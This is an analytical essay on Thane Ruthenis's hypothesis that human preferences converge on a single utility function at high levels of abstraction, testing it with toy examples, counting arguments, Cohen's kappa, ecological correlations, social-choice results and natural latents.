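# Whether human preferences converge on one utility function at a high level of abstraction

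## The hypothesis and the ideas it rests on

The convergence hypothesis is the claim that much of the conflict between people's preferences is about detail, and that most people want nearly the same thing when their preferences are described in general enough terms. It comes from Thane Ruthenis's *How Would an Utopia-Maximizer Look Like?*, posted to the forum LessWrong on 20 December 2023, which illustrates it with food. One person loves pizza and hates seafood so much that just knowing it exists offends them. Another loves seafood and feels the same way about pizza. Each would be disappointed by the other's perfect world, but both would be fairly happy in a world where everyone eats what they find tasty and nobody has to go near the food they hate, so in a sense both want tasty food. Ruthenis suggested that at a high enough level of description, most people's preferences become the same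 utility function over some variable. His candidates for the variable were eudaimonia (Aristotle's word for living and doing well), human flourishing and human empowerment.

The question matters to AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what people want. Anyone who hopes that a powerful system will bring about a good future for humanity assumes that some futures are good by humanity's own standards, and so that humanity roughly resembles a single agent with preferences. A commenter under the post objected that humanity is not one agent and has preferences only to the extent that individual people's preferences are similar. If the hypothesis is true, those preferences are similar at a high level of abstraction, and an AI system could pursue something that humanity as a whole can be said to want. Otherwise, somebody has to decide how to combine preferences that differ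 even at that level.

### Preferences and utility functions

A preference ordering ranks outcomes from better to worse. A utility function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. The numbers mean very little on their own. *Zero Utils*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of someone who prefers green tea to black. That person makes the same choice whether green tea is assigned 5 and black tea 1, or green tea 3.89 and black tea −300.

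The sizes of the gaps between utilities become meaningful when choices involve chance. Suppose the tea drinker ranks green tea above black tea and black tea above plain water, and must choose between black tea for certain and a lottery that yields green tea with probability *p* and water otherwise. If the drinker is indifferent when *p* is 0.7, then the gap between water and black tea is 70% of the gap between water and green tea. With water at 0 and green tea at 1, black tea is at 0.7. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that anyone whose choices under risk satisfy four axioms has a utility function of this kind. Its zero point and unit are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit, so multiplying every utility by the same positive number and adding the same constant (a positive affine transformation) gives a function that represents the same preferences.

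Two people have the same utility function when their scales match after a change of zero point and unit. This construction doesn't make one person's unit comparable with another's, which matters when the hypothesis fails and utilities have to be combined.

### Levels of description and cells

One can describe the air in a room by the position and speed of every molecule, or by its temperature. The molecular description belongs to the concrete level, which distinguishes an enormous number of states. Temperature belongs to an abstract level, where many of those states count as one. An abstract state's cell is the set of concrete states that count as that state. Ruthenis gives the example of "I'm happy", which is true of a person under a vast number of arrangements of the atoms in their body.

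Disagreements can be within a cell or between cells. If pizza and seafood both count as "tasty food", the pizza lover and the seafood lover have a within-cell disagreement about tonight's dinner, because they disagree about which form of the same abstract state is best. If one of them thinks people should eat well and the other thinks people should fast, they disagree about which abstract state is best, which is a between-cell disagreement. The convergence hypothesis is that there is little between-cell disagreement at high levels of abstraction.

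An agent can have a fixed abstract goal and leave almost all lower-level details open. One example is the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI system whose only goal is a universe full of paperclips. Ruthenis points out that such a system has no reason to freeze the paperclips in place. They can orbit one another, and the particles inside them can move as they normally would, because all of these states lie in one cell and have the same utility. He expects a system that maximizes a shared human goal to allow similar freedom, so that people could change, form new relationships and rearrange their societies without moving the world out of the best cell.

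Saying which concrete states belong in a cell can be hard even when the goal sounds simple. *Ontology identification*, an article on LessWrong, considers an AI system meant to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Diamond makes a good test because the amount of it seems to have a crisp definition in physics, namely the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. Even with such a definition, which flourishing lacks, the goal has to be linked to the world again if the system's way of representing carbon atoms changes over time.

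### From one person's wants to a single variable

Ruthenis starts his formal model with one person whose preferences are disorganized. Some are explicit and some are not. They include rules about what to do and wishes about how the world should be, and they concern anything from a sandwich to the fate of the species. Consulting them all at every decision would take far too much computation, so the person has a practical reason to tidy them. Ruthenis considers the tidying good if it preserves the ranking of actions, so that in every situation the person does what they would have done with the original preferences and enough time to think.

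Tidying first requires a common format. A rule such as "killing is bad" does not look like a utility function, so he treats it as a probability distribution over actions in which killing is very unlikely, and converts between the two with a formula known as the softmax:

P(x) = e^u(x) / Σ e^u(y), with the sum running over all available actions y.

He called the two formats isomorphic, meaning that one can convert between them without losing anything. Commenters disagreed. When he replied that utility functions survive any change that preserves the order of outcomes, another commenter pointed out that when risk is involved, only positive affine changes preserve preferences, and exponentiation is not affine. He conceded the point. If green tea has utility ln 2 and black tea 0, for example, the softmax gives them probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. Doubling both utilities leaves the person's preferences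 unchanged, but the probabilities become 4/5 and 1/5. He kept a narrower claim, that taking the logarithm of the distribution cancels the exponential, so maximizing expected utility is the same as minimizing the cross-entropy between the target distribution and the actual one (cross-entropy measures how badly one distribution fits another). The hypothesis does not depend on the conversion, though it assumes that moral rules can be translated faithfully into utilities.

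On Ruthenis's account, when a person's two utility functions, u₁ and u₂, recommend different actions, the person maximizes the sum u₁ + u₂, which nearly always favours one action. He takes a brief hesitation before a hard choice to be roughly the time the person needs to work out which action the sum favours. A simpler function, u₃, that ranks every situation as the sum does can replace it.

Then the wants have to move up. This part of the model has the following steps.

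1. Begin with a concrete model of the world that has a large number of variables, such as atoms or objects.
2. Group these variables and replace each group with one abstract variable, which can take fewer states than the group could.
3. Repeat, so that each model is simpler than the one below it. People give way to social groups, social groups to countries, and countries to civilization.
4. For each abstract state, work out how probable the various concrete states beneath it are. Ruthenis asks how happy his grandmother is likely to be, given the state of the world economy.
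5. Use these probabilities to carry the utility function up a level.

The last step is upward translation. He offers it only as a rough expression of the idea and admits to many complications. Reconstructed as a conditional expectation, it is

Uₙ₊₁(h) = Σ P(l | h) · Uₙ(l), with the sum running over the concrete states l in the cell of h.

In words, an abstract state gets the average utility of the concrete states in its cell, weighted by how probable they are.

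In a toy example Ruthenis gave in the comments, the world has six concrete states, *a* to *f*. The first three make up an abstract state *x*, and the last three make up *y*. Person A ranks *a* above *b* above *c*, person B ranks them the other way round, and both think *d*, *e* and *f* equally terrible. For instance, A might give *a*, *b* and *c* utilities of 10, 8 and 6, while B gives them 6, 8 and 10, and both give 0 to the rest. If the concrete states within each abstract state are equally probable, A and B have the same translated utility function, which assigns 8 to *x* and 0 to *y*.

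This result depends partly on the probabilities. If *a* has an 80% chance given *x*, and *b* and *c* have 10% each, then *x* is worth 9.4 to A and only 6.6 to B. Two people with the same concrete tastes can also have different abstract functions if they disagree about these probabilities.

Upward translation can also conflict with the requirement that the ranking of actions stay the same. The translated function gives the right ranking only if an action affects the concrete outcome solely through the abstract state it leads to. Ordering pizza and ordering fish both lead to "tasty food", so the translated function treats them as equal, even though a pizza lover does not. Translation discards the person's preferences among outcomes in the same cell, which matters when choosing between dishes but not when choosing between feast and famine.

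Higher levels of abstraction have fewer variables, so more of a person's wants map to the same one. Liking pizza and liking seafood both become liking tasty food, and liking Bob and liking Alice both become liking people. Ruthenis thinks one valued variable might plausibly remain at the top. He also expects different people to agree because abstract levels have fewer states, though he thinks this supports the hypothesis only slightly. Even if each person's wants reduce to a single variable, it takes a further argument to show that the variable is the same for everyone.

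### What the hypothesis claims

Write Ω for the highest level and w for a state of the world as described at that level. Each person i, out of about 8.1 billion, has a translated utility function Uᵢ^Ω. The strong version of the hypothesis is then

Uᵢ^Ω(w) ≈ Uₖ^Ω(w) for every pair of people i and k.

The sign ≈ has to allow for differences in zero point and unit, since those carry no information about preferences. Ruthenis does not say how close two utility functions must be to satisfy it. His statement of the hypothesis in words is also weaker than the formula, because it is about most people rather than every pair of people.

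The hypothesis requires people to value the same variable and also to rank its states alike. These requirements are easy to confuse, but people can meet the first without meeting the second. A nurse and a sadist both care a great deal about how much suffering there is, but they want opposite things.

Even a shared ranking is not a shared utility function. Suppose two people agree that a rich life is better than a modest one and a modest one better than a miserable one. Offered a coin toss between rich and miserable, the first takes it over a sure modest life, and the second refuses. With misery at 0 and riches at 1, the first person puts the modest life below 0.5 and the second puts it above. They would agree about every choice between certain outcomes and disagree about nearly every serious decision under risk, including how much danger to accept for the sake of a much better future. The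 strong version requires them to make such trade-offs alike as well. (When the abstract level has only two states, as in the toy example, this difference cannot show up at all: any two people who prefer *x* to *y* have the same utility function once zero and unit are set aside.)

The hypothesis could be about the preferences people have now or those they would have after learning more and thinking for longer. Convergence on reflection is a separate claim from convergence through abstraction, because reflection may also change what someone wants at the concrete level, whereas translation only redescribes it. The model partly combines the two, since it has people resolve their inner conflicts before their wants reach the most abstract level. A survey in which people did not agree on abstract goals would therefore be evidence against the claim that they agree now, but it would not show whether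 they would agree after resolving those conflicts.

### Ruthenis's own reservations

Ruthenis calls the idea a hypothesis and is reassured mainly that it can be stated coherently, which gives some hope of testing it. He also denies that any world could be perfect for everybody, because some people are sadists or would like to kill everyone, and their central wants directly oppose those of most others. Read literally, this rules out the strong version, which covers every pair of people, unless the sadist's wants change as they are made more abstract, but it is compatible with the claim about most people. The pizza lover example also ends happily only if hatred of seafood is not the core of that person's character.

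He is similarly cautious about the larger idea that humanity has been working towards the shared goal, very approximately, for its whole history. Power keeps changing hands. If pizza lovers rule for a century and seafood lovers for the next, their particular tastes might cancel out while both push the world towards tasty food. This would help explain why life has mostly got better, and it would give the notion of moral progress a basis. He does not strongly believe the idea, and he allows that the noise may be too great for it to be useful. The cancelling also requires that rulers' deviations have no common direction, but rulers of all tastes have tended to want to stay in power, and that deviation does not average out.

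The major problem, in his view, is that people have preferences about how their own values should be compiled. A deontologist, someone for whom certain acts are wrong whatever their results, may refuse to let money count at all in deciding whose life to save, and so reject a translation the model depends on. Somebody else may think it petty to let a fondness for pizza influence what a powerful AI system does with humanity's future, and so leave it out when moving to the higher level. And a person who wants to be good but would get a thrill from stealing usually tries to get rid of the thrill, rather than adding up the two preferences and looking for thefts that hurt nobody.

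Because of these cases, Ruthenis suspects that the only way to compile a person's values may be to simulate their mind. Even a simulation might give different answers depending on which experiences the simulated person has and in what order, and he regards the different endpoints as equally legitimate. He still thinks that his procedures describe what people do most of the time, and that the core idea survives. But if a person has several legitimate endpoints, there is no single function Uᵢ^Ω to compare with anyone else's, and the strong version needs a rule for choosing among them before it is definitely true or false.

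### Compromise, aggregation and the fallback

Convergence is different from compromise, in which people with different goals settle on something each can accept. Forethought's *Better Futures*, a series of essays on how to make the future go well, considers separately whether most people will aim at the good and what trade and compromise could achieve if only some do.

The argument in the comments over the toy example was about this distinction. Ruthenis called *b* the obvious compromise between A and B. A commenter replied that finding *b* meant going back to the concrete states, so the abstraction had saved no work, and that A and B could just as well fight over *a* and *c*. Ruthenis answered that nobody needs to pick *b*, because a random choice among the states in the cell of *x* leaves both people far better off than they would be under *y*.

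The commenter then replaced A with a human and B with a flatworm. Let *a* be the human's ideal world, *b* the world as it is, and *c* the flatworm's ideal world, and let the remaining states be worlds designed to be bad for both. The human and the flatworm now agree that *x* is better than *y*, but the human would not accept the flatworm's ideal world. Ruthenis replied that the human would still be quite happy there compared with the deliberately bad worlds, and that a finer description would allow a better deal, in which the cubic mile around the flatworm stays as it is and the human gets the rest of the universe. That seems right, but the deal is a bargain between parties who want different things, and working it out requires looking at what they want at the concrete level. Their agreement that *x* is better than *y* settles very little when the differences within the cell are this large.

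Aggregation, a third concept, combines many utility functions into one, whether or not they are alike. *Brief Question about FAI approaches*, a forum post about designs for "friendly AI", contrasts it with the search for a utility function that is universal across humans, which the post describes as enormously difficult and perhaps impossible. Aggregation would instead involve modeling every agent, predicting what each choice would lead to, and adding up the agents' utilities, with a limit on how large each can be. Because this method gives an answer for any population, even one whose members have nothing in common, the existence of a function that combines everyone's preferences is no evidence that those preferences converge.

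The economist John Harsanyi showed that, under certain conditions, a combined utility function must be a weighted sum of the individual ones, but his theorem does not supply the weights. A commenter under the post remarked that nobody has found them written in the universe. Another thought they might come from feelings rather than behaviour. Two people might make the same choices between chocolate and vanilla and climb the same number of stairs to get vanilla, though one feels strongly about everything and the other is placid. Their choices yield the same utility function, but it seems wrong to count them equally. If the strong version were true, the weights would hardly matter, because adding up copies of one ranking produces that same ranking whatever the weights are.

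If the hypothesis is false, Ruthenis's fallback is to multiply everyone's utilities together. He rejects the naive choice of adding them because a sum is vulnerable to "utility monsters", beings whose utility rises so steeply that the best total comes from giving them everything. Suppose one policy gives a monster 1,000 and an ordinary person 1, and another gives them 100 and 50. The first policy has the higher sum (1,001 against 150), but the second, more even policy has the higher product (5,000 against 1,000). A product falls towards zero whenever anybody's utility does, however well the others are doing. He hopes that the result would rank high by most people's standards, that it would be safe to give to an AI system as its goal, and that it might resemble the output of coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal to have AI act on what people would want if they knew more and thought longer.

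He says that maximizing the product effectively maximizes the expected utility of a randomly chosen human. Strictly, maximizing the sum does that, since a random person's expected utility is the sum divided by the number of people. Maximizing the product maximizes the expected *logarithm* of utility, and the logarithm protects people who have little.

The freedom to choose each person's zero and unit also affects how policies rank when utilities are combined. Suppose one policy gives two people utilities of 9 and 1, and another gives them 4 and 4. The first policy has the higher sum, 10 to 8. Multiplying the second person's scale by ten changes nothing about what that person wants, but it gives the second policy the higher sum, 44 to 19. The second policy has the higher product both before this change, 16 to 9, and after it, 160 to 90. But adding 10 to the second person's original scale,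 which also changes nothing about what they want, gives the first policy the higher product, 99 to 56. Multiplying utilities therefore removes the need to compare people's units but requires fixing everyone's zero, for instance at what each person would get without an agreement. People who would be badly off without an agreement would have reason to object to that choice.

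## Does having fewer abstract states make people agree?

Ruthenis's reason for expecting different people to agree, that abstract levels have fewer states, is a counting argument with these steps.

1. A more abstract level has fewer variables than the level below it. There are fewer stars than atoms, and fewer galaxies than stars.
2. Those variables have fewer possible states. A person has fewer moods than the atoms in their brain have arrangements.
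3. Upward translation is therefore many-to-one, so different concrete utility functions can become the same abstract one.
4. Some conflicting concrete preferences therefore become the same abstract preference.
5. At a high enough level, most people therefore have the same utility function.

Ruthenis asserts steps 1 to 4 in *How Would an Utopia-Maximizer Look Like?* but claims only that they slightly support step 5, the convergence hypothesis.

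Steps 1 and 2 are true of any abstract level, and step 3 follows from them. With six concrete states in two cells, a utility function is a list of six numbers and its translation is a list of two, so the translation loses information. For example, it stays the same if one state's utility rises by a point and that of an equally probable state in the same cell falls by a point. Step 4 is also true, because one pair of people with opposite tastes and equal averages is enough to prove it.

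Step 5 doesn't follow, because steps 3 and 4 are about which utility functions are possible, while step 5 is about the ones that 8.1 billion people have. Sorting those people by month of birth is also many-to-one. It guarantees that some of them share a month, but no month contains most of them.

Counting more carefully doesn't help, because every possible utility function has an opposite. Reversing the sign of all of someone's concrete utilities also reverses the sign of the averages. So for each possible person who prefers abstract state *x* to *y*, another prefers *y* to *x* by exactly as much. The possible functions therefore divide evenly between the two preferences, however few abstract states there are.

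Other counting arguments have the same weakness. A count gives a probability only if the possibilities are about equally likely. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, an essay on whether AI systems will learn to deceive the people who train them, includes a parody of a counting argument. Researchers trained a neural network on 992 four-digit addition problems. Such networks do well on new problems, even though almost none of the functions that fit the original 992 add correctly elsewhere. Counting functions would wrongly lead us to expect the network to fail, because training strongly favours some functions over others.

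There may not be a single right way to make possibilities equally likely. The forum post *counting arguments in ai safety* illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which asks how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. The answer is 1/3 if the chord's two endpoints are chosen at random, 1/2 if its midpoint is chosen at random along a radius, and 1/4 if its midpoint is chosen at random from the whole circle. The post still accepts counting as some evidence, but argues that it should count for less the further it is from the process that produces the outcome. Of all the DNA sequences that would build an organism as intelligent as a mouse, only a tiny fraction would give it legs, yet legs are common because evolution favours them. If people's abstract preferences do converge, the explanation will have to be a similar process,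 such as shared biology or shared conditions of life pushing most people's values the same way.

### The six-state example

The toy example with states *a* to *f* can seem to show that abstraction creates agreement. Person A might assign utilities of 10, 9 and 8 to *a*, *b* and *c*, while person B assigns 8, 9 and 10, and both assign 0 to *d*, *e* and *f*. If the states in each cell are equally probable, both people average 9 on *x* and 0 on *y*.

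But A and B's agreement at the abstract level was already there at the concrete level. Their utilities for the six concrete states have a correlation of 0.97, where 1 would mean that they had the same utility function apart from its zero point and unit. They differ by at most 2 points on any state, and both put at least 8 points between every state in *x* and every state in *y*.

We can replace B with someone who gives 0 to *a*, *b* and *c*, and 10, 9 and 8 to *d*, *e* and *f*. The same six states still become the same two cells, but this person averages 0 on *x* and 9 on *y*, the exact opposite of A.

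There are 720 ways to rank the six concrete states without ties, but only 2 ways to rank the abstract states *x* and *y*. Suppose two people have random, independent utilities. The chance that they rank the concrete states identically is 1/720. The chance that they rank *x* and *y* identically is 1/2, since the cells are the same size and each person is equally likely to prefer either one. This 360-fold increase is easy to mistake for convergence, but the chance that their rankings are exact opposites rises by the same amount. With six states, the two people agree about some comparisons and disagree about others in 718 of 720 cases, which is impossible with only two states.

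With two options, 1/2 is also the lowest chance of agreement possible in a large population. If a share *s* of people prefer *x* and the rest prefer *y*, two randomly chosen people agree with probability *s*² + (1 − *s*)², which is lowest when *s* is 1/2. If everyone's tastes were random, the split would be close to this, with about 4 billion people preferring each option. If nine in ten people preferred *x*, the probability of agreement would be 0.82, but the number of states gives no reason to expect a figure like that.

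Reducing everyone's wants to one variable isn't enough to make people agree, because even a variable with ten possible values can be ranked in 3,628,800 ways. A level of abstraction with only one state would give everyone the same utility function, but that function would be useless for choosing between actions, because every action would lead to the same state.

### Agreement beyond chance

Statisticians have a similar problem when they measure how often two people sort the same things into the same categories. Merging two categories never reduces the share of cases on which the two people agree, but it makes agreement by chance more likely. A common correction is Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the rate of agreement expected by chance from the observed rate, then divides the result by one minus the chance rate. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the chance rate.

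Warrens (2010), in *Cohen's kappa can always be increased and decreased by combining categories*, used data on 200 pairs of parents. Each parent chose which of three personality descriptions best fitted their oldest child. Merging two of the descriptions has quite different effects depending on which two are merged.

| Categories | Observed agreement | Agreement expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
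| All three separate | 70% | 41% | 0.492 |
| Types 1 and 2 merged | 82% | 74% | 0.308 |
| Types 1 and 3 merged | 80% | 58% | 0.524 |
| Types 2 and 3 merged | 78% | 50% | 0.560 |

The merger with the highest observed agreement has the lowest kappa. Warrens proved that almost any table with three or more categories contains one pair whose merger raises kappa and another whose merger lowers it. In data on the occupational status of 3,500 British fathers and their sons, one series of mergers from five categories to two raised kappa from 0.182 to 0.406, and another lowered it to −0.282.

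Reducing the possible rankings from 720 to 2 does not raise chance-corrected agreement among people with random tastes. They agree as often as chance predicts at both levels, so kappa is 0 at both. Abstraction can raise kappa when people's preferences have something in common, but only if the concrete states are grouped in a way that shows it, and a different grouping of the same states could hide it.

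### What averaging does to the correlation between two people

Counting identical rankings is a crude measure of agreement because it misses near matches. The correlation between two people's utilities is a better measure. It also doesn't depend on the zero point or unit of either person's utility function, which are arbitrary.

A simple model shows what upward translation does to this correlation. Suppose that a person's utility for a concrete state has two parts. One is the same for every state in the cell and reflects how much the person values that abstract state. The other is peculiar to the concrete state and reflects how much the person likes this particular form of it. Across cells, the common part has variance *B*, and two people's common parts have correlation *p*. The peculiar part has variance *W*, and two people's peculiar parts have correlation *q*. Assume that both people have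 the same variances, that the two parts are independent, and that the peculiar parts are independent from one state to another. The correlation between the two people at the concrete level is then

(*Bp* + *Wq*) / (*B* + *W*).

Upward translation averages over the *m* states in a cell, which are equally probable in this model. The common part comes through unchanged. Likes and dislikes of particular states partly cancel, so the variance of the peculiar part falls from *W* to *W*/*m*, and its covariance between the two people falls from *Wq* to *Wq*/*m*. The correlation at the abstract level is therefore

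(*Bp* + *Wq*/*m*) / (*B* + *W*/*m*).

As the cells get larger, this approaches *p*. (If *B* is 0, so that neither person cares about the abstract state as such, the correlation is *q* at both levels and averaging makes no difference.)

For example, if *B* is 1, *W* is 9 and *m* is 100, details account for nine tenths of the variation in what each person wants. The results for these values are as follows.

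| Between-cell correlation *p* | Within-cell correlation *q* | Concrete level | Abstract level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.83 |
| −0.9 | 0 | −0.09 | −0.83 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | −0.9 | −0.72 | 0.75 |
| −0.9 | 0.9 | 0.72 | −0.75 |

Abstraction reveals between-cell agreement that already exists but doesn't create any. Two people who seem to have almost nothing in common can turn out to be close allies or opponents. The pizza lover and the seafood lover are like the fourth row because they disagree about dishes but agree about eating well. The fifth row describes neighbours who like the same food, music and houses but want opposite things for their country.

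The model also supports the counting argument on one point, that quarrels about details are weak evidence against the convergence hypothesis. With these variances, a concrete correlation of 0.09 is compatible with perfect agreement between cells if *q* is about −0.01, and with perfect opposition if *q* is about 0.21. Such quarrels are equally weak evidence for the hypothesis, so Ruthenis's "slightly" seems about right if it means that the argument removes the objection that people quarrel about nearly everything.

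Agreement at one level of abstraction doesn't guarantee agreement at the next level up. Suppose people's utilities vary with the dishes they eat (variance 90, correlation 0), with their way of life (variance 9, correlation 0.9) and with what they think life is for (variance 1, correlation −0.9). If each abstract state groups 100 states of the level below, the correlation between two people is 0.07 at the lowest level, 0.66 at the middle level and −0.75 at the top. Someone who stopped at the middle level would wrongly conclude that preferences converge as states become more abstract.

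Sociologists have long known about this effect. Robinson's *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* used the 1930 United States census to compare correlations between individuals' traits with correlations between regional percentages. Among individuals, the correlation between being Black and being illiterate was 0.203. The correlation between the corresponding percentages was 0.773 across the 48 states and 0.946 across the nine larger census divisions. The same mathematics applies to preferences if we treat individuals in the census as concrete states, regions as cells, and two traits as two people's utilities.

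Immigrants were more likely to be illiterate than people born in the country, but places with more immigrants tended to have less illiteracy. The correlation between being foreign-born and being illiterate was 0.118 among individuals, −0.526 across states and −0.619 across divisions.

Robinson gave an exact equation connecting the correlation among individuals, the correlation across groups and the average correlation within groups. When both traits vary between groups to the same degree, it can take this form:

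overall correlation = *η*² × (correlation across groups) + (1 − *η*²) × (correlation within groups),

where *η*² is the share of the variation that lies between groups. If *η*² is small, the correlation across groups can be almost anything without much effect on the overall correlation. Robinson concluded that merging small areas into larger ones tends to make the group correlation numerically larger, and the immigrant figures show that this holds for negative correlations too. People's preferences could likewise become more opposed as their descriptions become more abstract.

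### Whether rankings of states settle rankings of cells

Upward translation needs more than a ranking of concrete states, because it averages utilities. Suppose two people both rank the six states *a*, *d*, *e*, *f*, *b*, *c* from best to worst. One assigns them utilities of 12, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the other assigns 12, 11, 10, 9, 1 and 0. The two would always make the same choice between concrete states they could have for certain. Both average about 4.3 on *x*, which contains *a*, *b* and *c*. But the first person averages 3 on *y* and the second averages 10, so the first prefers *x* and the second prefers *y*.

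Yakar Kannai and Bezalel Peleg proved in 1984 that a rule for ranking cells using only the ranking of states cannot rank every possible set of states while meeting two mild conditions. The Gärdenfors principle requires that adding an item better than everything in a set improves the set, and that adding an item worse than everything in it makes the set worse. Independence requires that if one set is strictly better than another, adding the same new item to both does not reverse their order. *Automated Search for Impossibility Theorems in Social Choice Theory* (2014) covers the theorem, which applies whenever there are at least six items, as in the toy example.

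Averaging can rank every set because it gives up independence. A menu with one dish worth 6 has a higher average than a menu with dishes worth 7, 5 and 4, whose average is about 5.3. Adding the same inedible dish, worth 0, to both menus changes the averages to 3 and 4, which reverses the order. The theorem is about ranking all possible sets, so it doesn't apply to someone who needs to compare only *x* and *y*. Even so, averaging is a substantive choice about how to value a group of states, and a person's concrete preferences don't require it.

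The Kelly extension is a more cautious rule that uses only the ranking of states and often gives no answer. *Manipulation of social choice correspondences under incomplete information* (2025) describes the rule, under which one set is at least as good as another only if every state in the first is at least as good as every state in the second. This is a natural test of Ruthenis's claim that both people in his example would be happy enough with any state in *x*. A and B pass it because each prefers the worst state in *x* to the best state in *y*.

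People with random tastes would rarely pass. The chance that someone ranks all three states in *x* above all three in *y* is 1/20. Two such people have a 1/200 chance of both ranking the same whole cell above the other, and a 1/200 chance of ranking the whole cells in opposite orders. In the remaining 99% of cases, at least one of them prefers some states in each cell to some in the other. With ten states in each cell, a person's chance of ranking all of *x* above all of *y* falls to 1 in 184,756. As cells grow at higher levels of abstraction, a preference between them is therefore a weaker guide to preferences between particular states, unless people's tastes already follow the cell boundaries.

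### The flatworm objection

Even passing the Kelly test may not be worth much. The commenter made this point with the example of the human and the flatworm, who agree that *x* is better than *y*, although much of what matters to each may depend on which state inside *x* occurs.

Ruthenis replies that even the flatworm's ideal world would be good compared with the deliberately bad ones. Whether this objection defeats that reply depends on the utilities. Suppose the human assigns 100 to the human's ideal world *a*, 60 to the world as it is, *b*, 2 to the flatworm's ideal world *c* and 0 to the bad worlds, and the flatworm assigns the same utilities with those of *a* and *c* swapped. Both prefer every state in *x* to every state in *y*, and both average 54 on *x*, so their abstract utility functions are the same. But each could lose 98% of the utility of their best outcome by getting the wrong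 state in *x*, compared with at most a fifth for A and B in the toy example.

Ruthenis suggested drawing a state in *x* at random. This is harmless for A and B, because the draw is worth 9 to each of them, the same as the compromise *b*. For the human and the flatworm, the draw is worth 54 to each, but the current world is worth 60. Both would do better to keep the current world, even though they agree completely at the abstract level.

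The reply is right if keeping the current world is dangerous. Suppose that world has a probability *r* of turning into one of the bad worlds. Its expected value is then 60(1 − *r*), which falls below 54 once *r* exceeds 10%, so both parties should then accept the draw. If the only alternative is the flatworm's ideal world, the human should accept it only when *r* is above about 97%. An abstract agreement that *x* is better than *y* is therefore useful to people who face a serious risk of *y*, but much less useful to people who are already safely in *x* and want to know what to do next.

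Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, worked out how similar the states in a cell must be for an agent to do well using only the abstract description. Their agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step and discounts future rewards by a factor *γ*, below 1, per step. The reward for an abstract state is a weighted average of the rewards in its cell, much as in upward translation. Suppose two states share a cell only if, for every available action, the highest total discounted reward the agent can get after taking it differs by at most *ε* between the two states. An agent that follows the best abstract policy then loses at most 2*ε*/(1 − *γ*)² compared with the best concrete policy.

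If *γ* is 0.9, for instance, total reward can never exceed 10, and the loss is at most 200*ε*. That limit is 2 when *ε* is 0.01, but it rises to 10 when *ε* is 0.05, which is only half a percent of the possible range. A limit of 10 guarantees nothing, because the agent can't lose more than the maximum total reward anyway. The guarantee therefore disappears quickly as cells come to contain states that matter differently to the agent, although the actual loss may be much smaller than this worst-case bound.

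Abel and colleagues group states by what they are worth to one agent. A cell is equally safe for several people only if each of them is nearly indifferent among all the states in it. A and B can share the cell containing *a*, *b* and *c* if they tolerate differences of 2 points, but the human and the flatworm would have to tolerate differences of 98. Splitting the cell into three would protect them both, but they would then disagree, because the human ranks the three in the order *a*, *b*, *c* and the flatworm ranks them in the order *c*, *b*, *a*.

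## Do people share the same abstract variables?

So far, A and B have sorted the six states into the same cells. A commenter on Ruthenis's post doubted that people who want different things would do this. The commenter agreed that an abstract description has less detail, but pointed out that its variables can connect to concrete states in many ways. For example, "good food" includes pizza for one person and fish for another. The commenter argued that the two people will never arrive at the same concept, however abstract their descriptions become, because their concepts will still correspond to different dishes.

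The commenter's other example has only two abstract states, "good" and "bad", and two actions, "stay" and "swap". Nearly everyone who describes the world this way will adopt the same policy: stay if the world is good and swap if it is bad. But suppose one person counts *a*, *b* and *c* as good, and another counts *d*, *e* and *f* as good. In state *a*, the first person stays and the second swaps. They follow the same policy but undo each other's work. The meaning of "good" guarantees that they agree on the policy, so their agreement is no evidence that they want the same things.

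### Whether the world supplies the cells

Ruthenis replied that abstractions are in the territory, meaning that the structure of the world determines them. For example, a long list of particles and the gravitational and electromagnetic forces between them might describe two astronomical bodies orbiting each other, even if the person holding the list doesn't know it. An algorithm that looks for simpler descriptions could discover the two bodies, and what it found would be a mathematical fact about the system, whatever anyone valued. Ruthenis accepted that values affect which systems people choose to model, since not everyone cares to model the publishing industry. But he thinks that once someone has chosen a system, its structure determines the abstractions.

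On this view, the abstract states would be neutral ones, such as State A and State B, rather than "good" and "bad", and the hypothesis is that everyone would prefer the same one. This answers the two-state example, because nobody can redefine State A to include whatever they like. It also makes the hypothesis easier to refute, since people might prefer different states.

Ruthenis also pointed out that the pizza lover and the seafood lover share the concept of food and both prefer food that is tasty to them. The commenter agreed that this is a good abstraction, but said that it is a concept about their values rather than an abstraction of them, and that it doesn't imply particular actions as a person's own values do. A cook who hears that the guests want "subjectively tasty food" still doesn't know what to make. The commenter seems right, although the cook does learn what to find out. A cook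 who knows each guest's tastes can please them both, but only by using two sets of tastes, and nothing so far shows that the guests want the same thing.

### Natural latents

Ruthenis's reply relies on the natural abstraction hypothesis, which the alignment researcher John Wentworth developed. According to this hypothesis, the information about a physical system that is relevant far away from it can be summarized briefly, and many different kinds of mind will come to use these summaries as concepts.

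In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) work out when concepts are certain to translate from one mind to another. Two observers, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two parts of the world but may explain them with different hidden variables, called latents. Each observer's latent has to satisfy *mediation*, which means that once someone knows the latent, learning about one part tells them nothing more about the other. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can be sure her latent is a function of Bob's exactly when hers also satisfies *redundancy*, which means that either part alone is enough to determine it. Anyone who knew the value of Bob's latent could then work out the value of Alice's. A latent that satisfies both conditions is called a natural latent.

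Their physical example is a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. Take two widely separated chunks of the gas, each with a huge number of molecules. Measuring either chunk gives a very precise estimate of the temperature, so temperature satisfies redundancy. Chaotic motion destroys other connections between the chunks, so once the temperature is known, the exact state of one chunk carries almost no information about the other. Temperature therefore satisfies mediation too. If Bob has never heard of temperature but has some variable that explains why the chunks resemble each other, Alice can be sure that his variable contains the temperature.

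Mediation means that any information the two chunks share must also be in Bob's latent. The chunks share the temperature, so Bob's latent determines it. For the converse, Bob could use the complete state of either chunk as his latent, because either one trivially satisfies mediation. So Alice's latent is a function of every latent Bob might choose only if each chunk determines it, which is the redundancy condition.

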